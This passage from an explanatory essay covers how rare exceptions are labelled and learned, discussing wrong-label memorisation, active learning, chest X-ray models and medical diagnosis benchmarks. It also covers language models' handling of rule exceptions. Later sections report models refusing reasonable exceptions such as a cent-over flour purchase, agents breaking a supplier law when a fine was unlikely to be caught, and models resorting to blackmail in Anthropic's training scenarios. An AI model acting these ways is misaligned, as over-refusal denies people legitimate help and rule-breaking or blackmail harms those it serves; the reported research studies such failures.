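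Memorisation creates a different blind spot, because a model that has memorised a wrong label no longer disagrees with it. This affects the table's second row and also ordinary documents with wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured the effect by fine-tuning pretrained image classifiers on labels that included known mistakes. In one data set, 39.4% of the labels were wrong. The model disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two passes through the data, but with only 0.6% after 40 passes, because it had memorised nearly all the wrong ones. Across the data sets with wrong labels in this comparison, 8% to 58% of the labels were wrong, but disagreement after 40 passes never exceeded 1.9%.

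Stopping training early keeps the signal but also produces false alarms. On a data set with 100 categories and clean labels, the model disagreed with 8.8% of the labels after two passes through the data. Some of these alarms are useful to someone looking for exceptions, because they should include cases that are unusual but correctly labelled. Only an expert can tell the exceptions from the mistakes.

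The best time to stop training is uncertain. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) found that pretrained language models such as BERT learn general patterns first and memorise individual cases in a later, distinct phase. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found the same order in arithmetic. Language models trained on false sums such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 first gave the correct answer, 5485, and only later the false one. But *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that, early in training, the models in its arithmetic experiments memorised wrong labels faster than they fitted correct ones. Each training step in those experiments used the whole data set, which can give each wrong label more influence than a correct one. Bridgewater's model disagreed with some of its labels, so it had not memorised them all, but how many it had memorised is unknown.

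A simple precaution is to predict each label with a model that never trained on it. Confident learning, an established method for finding wrong labels, splits the data into parts and trains a separate model to predict each part. Li and colleagues found that it flagged 93 examples for every 100 wrong labels, and 85% of the flags were correct. It required four extra rounds of training. They also developed an audit that needs only the finished model. For each example, the audit checks which of the model's parameters the label would change most, and whether that pattern fits another class better. It flagged 74 examples for every 100 wrong labels, and 94% of the flags were correct.

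Neither method solves the problem in the third row. Most of the wrong labels the audit missed were for a class easily confused with the right one. In a test with 1,000 classes, the audit caught 97% of the labels that the researchers had changed to a random species, but only 49% of those changed to a related one. A non-expert who mistakes an exception for the ordinary case it resembles makes an error of the second kind.

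### The price of fifty exceptions

Suppose an expert label costs c dollars and exceptions make up a share f of all cases. Labelling cases at random until 50 exceptions turn up costs, on average:

cost = 50 × c / f

If 1% of cases are exceptions, finding 50 of them takes 5,000 labels on average, which costs $500,000 at $100 per label. Because the number found varies by chance, a 95% probability of getting at least 50 requires about 6,200 labels.

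A targeted search looks first for cases likely to be exceptions and sends only those to the expert. If it makes exceptions 40 times as common among the labelled cases as in the whole collection, the cost falls by the same factor:

| Frequency of the exception | Random sampling | Targeted search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 labels, $500,000 | 125 labels, $12,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 labels, $5 million | 1,250 labels, $125,000 |
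| 1 in 2,000 | 100,000 labels, $10 million | 2,500 labels, $250,000 |

The factor of 40 comes from a favourable example at Google. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method for detecting unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait. Unsafe advertisements make up less than 1% of the traffic. A language model labelled a large collection of advertisements, and experts then judged pairs that were very similar but had received different labels. About 40% of the resulting set was unsafe. Since each pair contained one advertisement that the model had called unsafe, this selection tends to produce a high share, and a search for a subtler exception might do much worse.

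Quick judgements can also serve as the filter. At $50 an hour, a 30-second look costs about 42 cents. Suppose such a look flags 10% of cases and catches 80% of the exceptions. Finding 50 exceptions at a frequency of 1% would then take 6,250 quick looks and 625 careful labels, for a total of about $65,000. This saves a lot of money, but the 20% of exceptions that the quick looks miss are the ones that look ordinary at first glance, so the predictor will get no examples of those.

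The ordinary cases collected by random sampling are still useful, because they help define what an exception is not. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tested simple classifiers on tasks that included spotting spam. With one to ten examples of spam, training on many legitimate messages instead of an equal number raised the chance that a classifier ranked a spam message above a legitimate one by an average of 4.5 percentage points. With 50 to 150 examples of spam, the extra legitimate messages did not change that chance.

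The budget also has to cover testing. If a predictor gets 40 of 50 test exceptions right, its accuracy is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. A project that wants 50 exceptions for training and another 50 for testing must pay for both sets. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the number of test labels needed by using a model that takes less compute to choose which cases to label. The method estimates average error, though, so a developer interested in exceptions would have to apply it to them separately.

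### Choosing which cases to label

Active learning repeatedly trains a predictor on the labels collected so far and uses it to choose the next cases for the expert to label. A common rule is to choose the cases on which the predictor has the lowest confidence. This rule works for exceptions only if the predictor's confidence on them is low.

In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested what happens when the first labelled examples cover only part of the target category. They trained predictors to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. The first 100 labelled comments included 50 examples of this hate speech, all directed at Muslims, as might happen if someone had found them by keyword search. They then measured how many comments attacking other religions the finished predictor could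 recognise.

Choosing the cases the predictor was least confident about produced a predictor that found only 2% of these comments, fewer than with random sampling. A predictor that has seen only anti-Muslim examples may be confident that an antisemitic comment is harmless, so this rule never selects it. Discriminative active learning, which chooses the comments least like those already labelled, produced one that found 55%. Its F1 score was not significantly different from the best strategy's, so most of this difference did not show up in overall scores. But the result comes from only 63 test comments, and under every strategy, fewer than one in five of the predictor's flags were correct. On a collection of news articles, where the target was easier to recognise, almost every strategy found the missing group.

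The benefit of active learning also varies by task. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared four selection strategies on hate speech from TikTok and found that none reliably beat random sampling. Labelling 25,000 items with a language model gave the best results with three of the four classifiers tested, at about a tenth of the cost of human labels. Like other quick judgements, a language model's labels are a poor substitute for a careful expert's in cases where the two would disagree.

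Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, 2026) combine the two ideas by accepting a pretrained model's labels where it is confident and asking a person to label the rest. They report needing less than half as many human labels as the best rival method. Their results suggest that the reduction depends on how accurate the pretrained model is on the task. With labels for 10% of an unbalanced set of images, their method reached 40.9% accuracy on new images, averaged over the classes, compared with 28.8% for random sampling. The pretrained model alone scored 43.1%. On news articles, where the pretrained model scored only 7.0%, their method reached 61.7% and random sampling 62.0%.

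Better labels can matter as much as better selection. Krause and Chang fine-tuned a 3.25-billion-parameter model on either 100,000 labels from crowd workers or 250 to 450 expert labels on selected cases. They measured the model's agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Switching from crowd to expert labels raised kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier of two tasks and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one, but a smaller model barely improved.

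The crowd workers had a kappa of only 0.59 with the experts on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. No model in the experiment trained on expert labels for randomly chosen cases, so the gain could have come from the selection, the experts or both. Even the better model's agreement with the experts was well below the experts' agreement with each other, which was about 0.8.

An expert can also give more than a label in each answer. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of question about whether words are positive or negative, using measured human response times and simulated answers. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

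| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most extreme of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

The richer questions roughly halve the time the expert needs. But the method assumes that an expert's scores rise steadily in one direction through the space that represents the words. An exception breaks this trend, so a ranking that includes one could make the predictor less accurate on ordinary cases too.

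Someone who can describe an exception may be able to search for it without labelled examples. *SYNAPSE-G* (2025) uses a language model to generate examples of a rare event, then searches for real cases that resemble them. A Bridgewater analyst could do this for articles in which a territorial dispute leads to tariffs. It would not have worked for the student who passed with a 2, because nobody knew such a pass was possible until the committee awarded it.

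Random sampling can turn up exceptions that nobody has thought of, but a small sample is unlikely to include the rarest. If a project can get 1,000 labels and uses 200 on randomly chosen cases, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one exception of a type that makes up 1.5% of cases. For a type that makes up 0.1%, the chance is 18%.

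## Chest X-rays and the diagnosis of rare diseases

A predictor can also learn from records that experts produce in their ordinary work. Radiologists write a report on almost every X-ray they read, so a large hospital already has many thousands of images with expert descriptions. The descriptions cover rare findings as well as common ones, so a model might learn about exceptions without anyone paying for extra labels.

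In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist, answered in 2019 that radiologists know the long tail of diseases that are individually uncommon but together affect many patients. *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* (Agarwal, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether radiologists still had an advantage over AI on these diseases.

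### Twelve labels or whole reports

The study compared 227 radiologists with two models, CheXpert (2019) and CheXzero (2022). The results are dated, but they are still useful for comparing two ways of training.

CheXpert is a conventional supervised model. It was trained on 224,316 X-rays from Stanford's hospital, labelled for 12 findings, and can predict only those 12. CheXzero was trained without a list of findings, on more than 377,000 X-rays and 227,000 written reports from another collection, and learned to predict whether a text belongs with an image. To check an X-ray for a finding, the user supplies one phrase that asserts the finding and one that denies it, and the model compares how well each fits the image. The user can add a finding by writing a new pair of phrases, whereas CheXpert would need a new set of labels.

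The radiologists worked without AI help. Each read between 30 and 120 X-rays from a set of 324 that neither model had trained on, and gave a probability for each of 79 findings. CheXpert's 12 findings accounted for less than 60% of the positive findings in the set.

A definitive test often doesn't exist for what an X-ray seems to show. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used a panel of chest specialists as the standard and averaged their probabilities. They measured agreement with the panel by concordance:

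concordance = P(pᵢ > pⱼ, given that qᵢ > qⱼ)

Here i and j are two X-rays, p is the score from a radiologist or model, and q is the panel's average probability for the same finding. Concordance is the share of pairs that the radiologist or model puts in the same order as the panel, with a tie counting as half. Perfect agreement scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| | Findings assessed | Average concordance on those | Average over all 79, with guesses for the rest |
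|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 79 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| CheXzero | 79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert | 12 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

CheXpert had the best average on its own 12 findings, 0.72, but the worst on the full list of 79, because it made no predictions for the other 67. Its last figure, (12 × 0.72 + 67 × 0.5) / 79, counts each of those 67 as 0.5.

The radiologists' concordance of 0.58 may be low partly because the measure gives only half credit for ties. Suppose the panel gives four X-rays probabilities of 2%, 5%, 30% and 80%. A radiologist who answers 0%, 0%, 0% and 90% has picked out the only likely case, but three of the six pairs are ties. The other three are in the right order, so the radiologist's concordance is 0.75. A model with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 orders five of the six pairs correctly, for a concordance of 0.83. Doctors lose credit for ties when they round small probabilities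 to zero, and a model avoids this by giving every image a slightly different score.

### What happened as findings became rarer

Agarwal and colleagues divided CheXpert's 12 findings into three groups of four by prevalence, the share of cases with the finding: under 2%, 2% to 5.5%, and above 5.5%. CheXpert did significantly worse on the rarest group than on either of the others, as one would expect of a model that depends on labelled examples. The radiologists also did modestly worse on rarer findings. CheXzero's results varied less with prevalence, and it beat the radiologists in all three groups.

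Four findings per group is a small sample. An earlier draft of the paper, *Comparative Advantage of Humans vs AI in the Long Tail*, splits all 79 findings into three groups instead. On the rarest group, with a prevalence below 0.2%, the radiologists were only marginally better than guessing, and CheXzero was significantly better than the radiologists. CheXzero's concordance also varied much more from finding to finding (0.45 to 0.94) than the radiologists' did (0.52 to 0.72).

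The published paper concludes that models like CheXzero have surpassed radiologists in the long tail "in terms of predictive ability". At a prevalence below 0.2%, we would expect fewer than one case of each finding among the 324 X-rays. For such findings, the comparison mostly measures whose scores better match the panel's slight suspicions about X-rays that probably don't show the finding. It is weak evidence of who would recognise the disease in a patient who had it.

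The researchers also measured how far each probability lay from the panel's, and some of their conclusions changed. They consider this measure misleading for rare diseases, because anyone who always answers "almost certainly not" will be close to the panel. Both measures are less reliable because the set contained so few real cases.

### Why a good ranking is not yet a diagnosis

To act on a score, a hospital has to choose a cutoff. The right one depends on the probability of disease and on the cost of each kind of mistake. If missing a case is k times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act when:

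probability of disease > 1 / (1 + k)

With k = 99, the threshold is 1%. Concordance depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank X-rays perfectly even if its scores are far from the true probabilities. Converting scores into probabilities requires labelled cases, and a rare finding may have only a few.

When a finding is rare, false alarms can also far outnumber correct flags. Suppose 50 of 10,000 X-rays show a finding, and a predictor with a given cutoff flags 45 of them and 10% of the rest. That makes 45 correct flags and 995 wrong ones, so only about 4% of flags are correct. This predictor would still rank cases far better than CheXzero did on average. It might help decide which X-rays a radiologist reads first, but it could not make the diagnosis alone.

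### What a model can learn from reports

Broad training reduces the need for task labels partly because it includes more examples of rare findings. A finding that radiologists mention in one report out of 2,000 would appear about 114 times in 227,000 reports, but only once on average in a project with 2,000 labelled cases. Reports on rare and common diseases also share words for shape, position and density, so a model that has learned how these features look on an X-ray may recognise a combination it has rarely seen.

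Training a model on X-rays and their reports should work badly for findings that radiologists seldom write down. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that don't matter to the patient's care. If reports mention a minor abnormality in only one of every ten X-rays that show it, the model learns from the other nine to match that visual sign with text that omits it. More reports of the same kind would leave out the same findings.

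A finding can also appear in many reports and still be hard to see in the images. The radiologist may know about it from the patient's history or an earlier scan and mention it in the report, even though the image shows little sign of it. The model may then learn to associate the finding with something else that tends to appear in the same images, such as a tube or a wire. Either problem could explain CheXzero's wide range of scores, but with so few positive cases, some of that range could be chance.

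A third kind of failure appears in more recent models that take an image and a question and answer in words. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five such models on seven common findings, using 432 X-rays with each finding and 432 without it. They set one model aside because it answered "no" to almost everything. The table gives results for the other four, including the share of positive cases each detected for two of the findings. Infiltration means abnormally dense areas in the lung.

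| Model | Accuracy over all seven findings | Infiltrations detected | Collapsed lungs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 60.4% | 37.7% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 58.6% | 67.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 64.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 40.0% | 0% |

Kale and Bajwa present this as a failure that averages hide, which is only partly fair. The two models that found no collapsed lungs had averages barely above the 50% expected from guessing, which was reason enough to distrust them. MedGemma is a better example, because it had the highest average but missed more than 60% of the collapsed lungs. Lingshu found two-thirds of them despite having a lower average.

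The two failing models contained the relevant information. Their own answers were always "no", but a simple linear classifier trained on their internal activations could detect collapsed lungs. HuatuoGPT and Lingshu are both fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL, yet one kind of medical fine-tuning left the failure in place and the other came with a large improvement. The information a model gains in pretraining can therefore be quite different from the information it uses in its answers.

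Increasing model size helped MedGemma much more than Qwen2.5-VL. A Qwen2.5-VL model with ten times as many parameters found 4% of the collapsed lungs, while a larger MedGemma found 57%. The test did not include the strongest commercial models, so it does not show how common such failures are among them. Collapsed lungs are also relatively common, and there is no reason to be confident that a model that misses them would detect rarer findings.

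### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

A model can also do well on a finding overall but badly on the patients who most need it. The collapsed-lung model that used chest drains as a shortcut did much worse on untreated patients than its overall score suggested. Its flags were also less reliable for these patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a flag was correct 90% of the time if the patient had a drain and 60% of the time if not.

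Hidden stratification occurs when a class contains unlabelled subpopulations on which a model performs differently. A model that uses chest drains as a shortcut for detecting collapsed lungs can also produce unequal results for different kinds of patient. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap between men and women in how well models detect collapsed lungs. The gap was significant when the data kept their natural mix of drains, which were more common in one sex, but not after the researchers balanced the share of patients with drains. They attribute a large part of the gap to the shortcut.

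Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding such groups, two of which rely on an expert. In the first, the expert lists the important subpopulations in advance and labels them in the test set, but this covers only groups the expert has thought of. In the second, the expert looks for a pattern in the model's errors, which is how a radiologist noticed the drains. A very rare group may produce too few errors to reveal a pattern.

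The third way is to let a program sort the test images into clusters by the model's internal features and then compare error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 84% of the images in the low-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. For limb X-rays, the clusters hardly separated the known subpopulations. The researchers considered only clusters of more than 100 images, so a group with ten test cases could not have formed its own cluster.

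*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out another limit of clustering images by a network's own features. Training encourages the network to discard variations that don't matter for the label, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If such a difference still causes errors, the clusters may not reveal it, because the network has largely discarded the information that would separate the images.

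### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a predictor misses a rare finding. If the true miss rate is e, and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n positive cases is:

(1 − e)^n

With e = 5% and n = 60, the chance of finding every case is 4.6%. So if a predictor finds all 60, the hospital can be 95% confident that the predictor misses no more than about 5% of such cases. If it misses one of the 60, the upper limit rises to about 7.7%.

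Finding the 60 cases is the hard part. At a prevalence of 0.5%, it takes 12,000 X-rays on average, and about 14,700 for a 95% chance of getting at least 60. The number needed is roughly three divided by the miss rate one wants to rule out, and dividing again by the prevalence gives the number of images:

| Miss rate to rule out | Positive cases needed, with no misses | Images at 0.5% prevalence | Images at 0.05% prevalence |
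|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 30 | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Above 5% | 60 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| Above 1% | 300 | 60,000 | 600,000 |

The 324 X-rays in the 2024 comparison would contain one or two cases of a finding with a prevalence of 0.5%. For 45 of the 79 findings, the panel judged no X-ray more likely than not to show the finding, so nobody could have measured a miss rate for those. This is partly why Agarwal and colleagues chose concordance, which they could calculate without any clear positive cases.

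Even large collections soon have too few cases when a test divides patients into groups. Kale and Bajwa drew their images from a collection of 112,120 and wanted equal numbers by sex and age. They had to drop pneumonia because the collection had only five positive cases among men aged 80 or over. Hidden stratification makes the shortage worse. If 80% of collapsed lungs have a drain, a test needs about 300 cases to include 60 without one.

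A hospital can save time finding test cases by searching old reports for the name of the disease. But the search will mostly return cases that a radiologist noticed, so the test will leave out many of the cases that are hardest to see, and the measured miss rate will probably be too low. Measuring false alarms also requires a separate sample of ordinary X-rays, which is easy to get.

If the hospital only needs to know how a predictor does on rare diseases in general, it can pool their cases. It can estimate the average as precisely from sixty cases of sixty different diseases as from sixty cases of one disease. But with only one case of each, it can't tell which diseases the predictor always misses.

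### Microsoft's test on very hard cases

A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 pools cases in this way. It tested the MAI-DxO system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of them. Physicians working alone scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

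Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the simulation in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the research. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file reveals only what the physician or system asks for. If the file doesn't cover a test, the model invents a result that fits the case. Another language model scores how well the final diagnosis matches the published one, from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

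The standard here is the published diagnosis, whereas the 2024 comparison measured agreement with a panel's opinion. The difference matters on cases this hard because a predictor that reproduced the physicians' answers perfectly would have scored 36%. Collecting more of their labels would therefore have been a poor way to build a better diagnostician.

Much of the system's ability seems to come from broad pretraining. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% on the hard cases with only a short general prompt. MAI-DxO, which has a single model play five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis, improved the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points. The format also allowed the system to request facts it lacked. A predictor that receives only a fixed list of marks or a single X-ray can't do that, and may fail on an exception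 because it lacks one fact.

The scores may still overstate how well the system would perform in a hospital. Journals publish these cases because they are instructive, and a language model may have read some of them in training. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases partly to check for this. The physicians were generalists working without colleagues, while in practice many of these patients would see a specialist. A set of very hard cases also gives little idea of how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a common one. The emergency cases are better evidence of this, and the system did well on them too.

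Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This will again measure agreement with experts, so when the system and the physicians disagree about an unusual patient, the researchers will need a later test result or the course of the illness to tell which was right.

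## Exceptions to everyday rules and what explanations add to labels

Judging a rare diagnosis takes a specialist, but almost anyone can judge an exception to an everyday rule. For example, a pilot may skip the queue at airport security, although the rule against cutting in line doesn't mention pilots. Researchers can therefore collect many of these judgements cheaply, ask people for their reasons, and test whether the reasons improve a model's predictions on new cases.

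### Queues, painted mailboxes and cannonballs

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early test of this kind, MoralExceptQA. It contains 148 short stories, each about whether someone may break a rule: no cutting in line (66 stories), no interfering with other people's property (54), or no cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp (28). The correct answer is the one most people gave, so the test measures how well a model predicts lay judgement. People allowed the exception in 39% of the stories.

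The stories vary the rule's purpose, the benefit of breaking it and the harm. In some, the camp bans cannonballs because splashes ruin the children's art, and in others because the noise distracts the children. A child who makes a big splash but little noise defeats the purpose of the first ban but not the second. In the property stories, a stranger offers Hank between $100 and $1 million to damage his neighbour's property, or threatens to kill Hank's son if he refuses. The damage ranges from painting a mailbox blue to demolishing the house. 3% of people would let Hank break all the neighbour's windows for $100, but 87% would let him paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save his son.

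The table shows how some systems of the time scored. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", weighted by how common each answer is.

| Method | Accuracy | Weighted F1 (out of 100) | Share of errors that were wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.8% | 49.4 | 40% |
| Always "no" | 60.8% | 46.0 | 100% |
| Delphi++, trained on over 1.7 million moral judgements | 62.2% | 58.3 | 77% |
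| InstructGPT | 64.4% | 53.9 | 99% |
| InstructGPT with the MoralCoT prompt | 66.1% | 64.5 | 67% |

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was barely more accurate than always refusing to allow an exception. When Jin and colleagues asked it about the purpose of the rule, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 37% for guessing. In 79% of cases, its explanation quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances. The MoralCoT prompt had it address the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before answering. This produced far more correct exceptions but also more wrong ones, so accuracy rose by less than two percentage points.

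### Flour that costs a cent too much

These models are long out of date, but a later study found similar rigidity in much stronger ones. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and six levels of violation. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, and the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25. Each of 303 people saw one randomly chosen level of each scenario, answered yes or no, and then explained their answer.

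When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people would buy it, but most of the models refused. People also adjusted to the size of the violation. 90.6% refused to deliver a pizza 15 miles beyond a restaurant's delivery area, but 59.6% agreed to deliver one a hundredth of a mile beyond it. Thirteen models from four developers were stricter than people. OpenAI's models as a group refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, and Google's Gemini models, the most flexible, did so in 48 of the 60.

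The participants were lay people in the United States, and professionals might follow such policies more closely. The models also made the decisions themselves, whereas Jin and colleagues tested how well models predict what people would allow. A model that refused to buy the flour might still have correctly predicted that most people would buy it. The difference in behaviour could therefore come from a developer's preference for obedience or from a failure to recognise exceptions.

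Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step made little difference. Its refusal rate differed from people's by an average of 45.3 percentage points without the reasoning and 40.6 points with it.

### Training on answers and on explanations

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on the participants' responses, using either the yes-or-no answers alone or the answers with explanations. They measured the result by the average gap over the combinations tested:

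gap = average of |model's refusal rate − people's refusal rate|

| Model | Untrained | Trained on yes-or-no answers | Trained on explanations | Trained on explanations, tested on new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o did much better with 50 explanations per scenario than with 303 yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets, so the comparison is not exact. The result for answers covers four scenarios, and the result for explanations covers those four plus the flour scenario.

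However, Gemini did better with the answers alone when it was trained on all ten scenarios with 303 responses per scenario. One possible reason is that a response with an explanation averaged just over 18 words, only one of which was the decision, so most of the training goes into reproducing the wording of the explanation. Yes-or-no answers from 303 people also show directly how often people refuse at each level, which is what the gap measures.

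The figures for familiar scenarios are also weak because the same people's answers were used for both training and scoring. For a fairer test, the researchers trained each model on one scenario and tested it on the other nine. A model trained on the flour scenario, for example, was tested on loans and pizza deliveries. Both models still came much closer to people's answers than their untrained versions did. About 50 people judged each combination, so even a model that predicted the true refusal rates exactly would show a gap of about 5 points by chance.

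When the researchers shuffled the six levels within the scenarios, the models' refusal rates matched people's less well, which means the models had learned not just to say yes more often but also that small violations are more acceptable. But in six of the ten scenarios the violation is a number on the wrong side of a limit, and a model could do well on many of them by learning to accept near misses. Accepting near misses would not have helped with the student who passed with a 2. The study also has no transfer figures for models trained on answers alone, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused the transfer.

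Anthropic found a larger benefit from reasons when it trained its model Claude to behave ethically. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios that tempt a model to pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Training on about 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations cut the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons, training cut the rate to about 3%. Claude wrote those responses under extra instructions, so they may also have been better in other ways. The experiment also measured the model's conduct rather than its agreement with any expert.

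### Tests of later models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the ten scenarios with models from 2026. Related tests suggest that models have learned more about exceptions than their refusals imply, but can also err in the opposite direction.

According to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), language models' ratings of whether someone has broken a rule depend on both the rule's wording and its purpose, as people's do. In *From Literal to Liberal*, Khan (2025) tried to bring out this knowledge with a prompt that told GPT-4o to identify the user's goal, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the results of keeping and breaking it. GPT-4o gave the answer Khan considered right in 19 of 20 scenarios with the prompt and 16 without it. The difference could be chance, and Khan both wrote the prompt and decided which answers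 were right.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose. Newer models from most developers tended to follow the rules more than older ones. Sauter and Schirmer then added details that change people's judgements, such as making the person in danger a relative. In a small survey, such relationships affected people most, while most models responded more to a statement of the consequences. A model could agree with people fairly often on the original stories and still respond to different details than people do, so high agreement on ordinary cases is poor evidence that a model shares people's reasons.

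A purchasing experiment shows the danger of too much flexibility. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) told twelve models that the law required environmentally certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. Across the same set of conditions, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the prompt stated only the requirement, but did so only 34% of the time when the prompt added that a violation carried a $2,400 fine and was unlikely to be caught. A developer who trained a model to accept the extra cent would need to check that the training had not also made it more likely to break rules like this one.

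### What a reason rules out

A label records the expert's decision, and an explanation can also identify the features that decided the case. For example, the expert described earlier gives a high score only when three particular features out of 20 are present together. If the first high-scoring case has five of the 20 features, the label leaves ten possible combinations, because there are ten ways to choose three features from five, while an explanation that names the three features leaves one.

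More labels could also settle the question, but they would have to come from other exceptions, which are hard to find. When a judgement takes hours of research, writing down the reason takes little extra time. Asking for the reason can also reveal a mistake, since an expert who entered the wrong score will struggle to justify it.

Sometimes labels alone can't show the reason for a preference, however many there are. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a person who teaches a robot to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the robot to take the large one. The learner can't tell whether size or colour matters until it encounters a large blue box, unless the person adds the explanation "because it is larger".

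Their method first turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, which a language model produces. A second network turns each recorded movement of the robot into a list of the same length, φ. The method then splits φ into two parts:

part along the reason = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) × ψ

remainder = φ − part along the reason

Training pushes the part along the reason to account for the preference. In the version that did best here, it also pushes the remainder to score the same for both movements. This discourages the network from using colour, which is unrelated to the stated reason.

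Hwang and colleagues trained models on simulated cubes and then swapped the colours. In a two-task experiment, a model trained without reasons identified the preferred movement in 60% of comparisons on the picking task. Adding the reasons as an extra prediction target raised this only to 62%, while the new method reached 82%. It still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. But a program had supplied the reasons, and they were always true. The advantage also varied by task, and on one of the four tasks in a larger experiment, the method did slightly worse than training without reasons.

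Other ways of restraining a model can work as well as reasons. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three annotators compared the behaviour of trained agents without knowing which method had produced it. At one setting, adding reasons to the preferences raised the annotators' score for the behaviour from 33% to 65%. Preferences with regularisation, an extra penalty during training, scored 68% without reasons and 67% with them.

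### Rubrics learned from a few examples

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a judgement. It resembles an explanation that applies to many cases, and a language model can follow it without further training. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric from 70 comparisons between chatbot answers. For each comparison, the model proposed criteria that would explain the preference, checked whether they led to the right choice, and revised them if not. A program then kept the criteria that differed most from one another and stopped when new comparisons added little. This produced about 60 criteria under five headings.

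With this rubric, the model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench2, a test of judgements about chatbot answers. A model of the same size trained on 26 million comparisons scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that human preferences have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a small set of criteria governs them.

However, much of the result comes from pretraining. Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% with no rubric and 78.9% with a general-purpose prompt written by people, so the 70 comparisons added only two points to that prompt's score. Another trained model in the same table, built on Llama, scored 86.5%. The program also stopped when new criteria began to resemble the old ones, which does not test whether the rubric covers rare cases. A consideration that decides 1% of comparisons has about a 50% chance of being absent from a sample of 70.

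*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) makes a similar claim based on 18,319 comparisons. The researchers used GPT-4o to suggest reasons for each choice, which produced 4,469 different preferences, and grouped these into 230 categories. The 21 largest categories, such as clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, covered more than 89% of the preferences.

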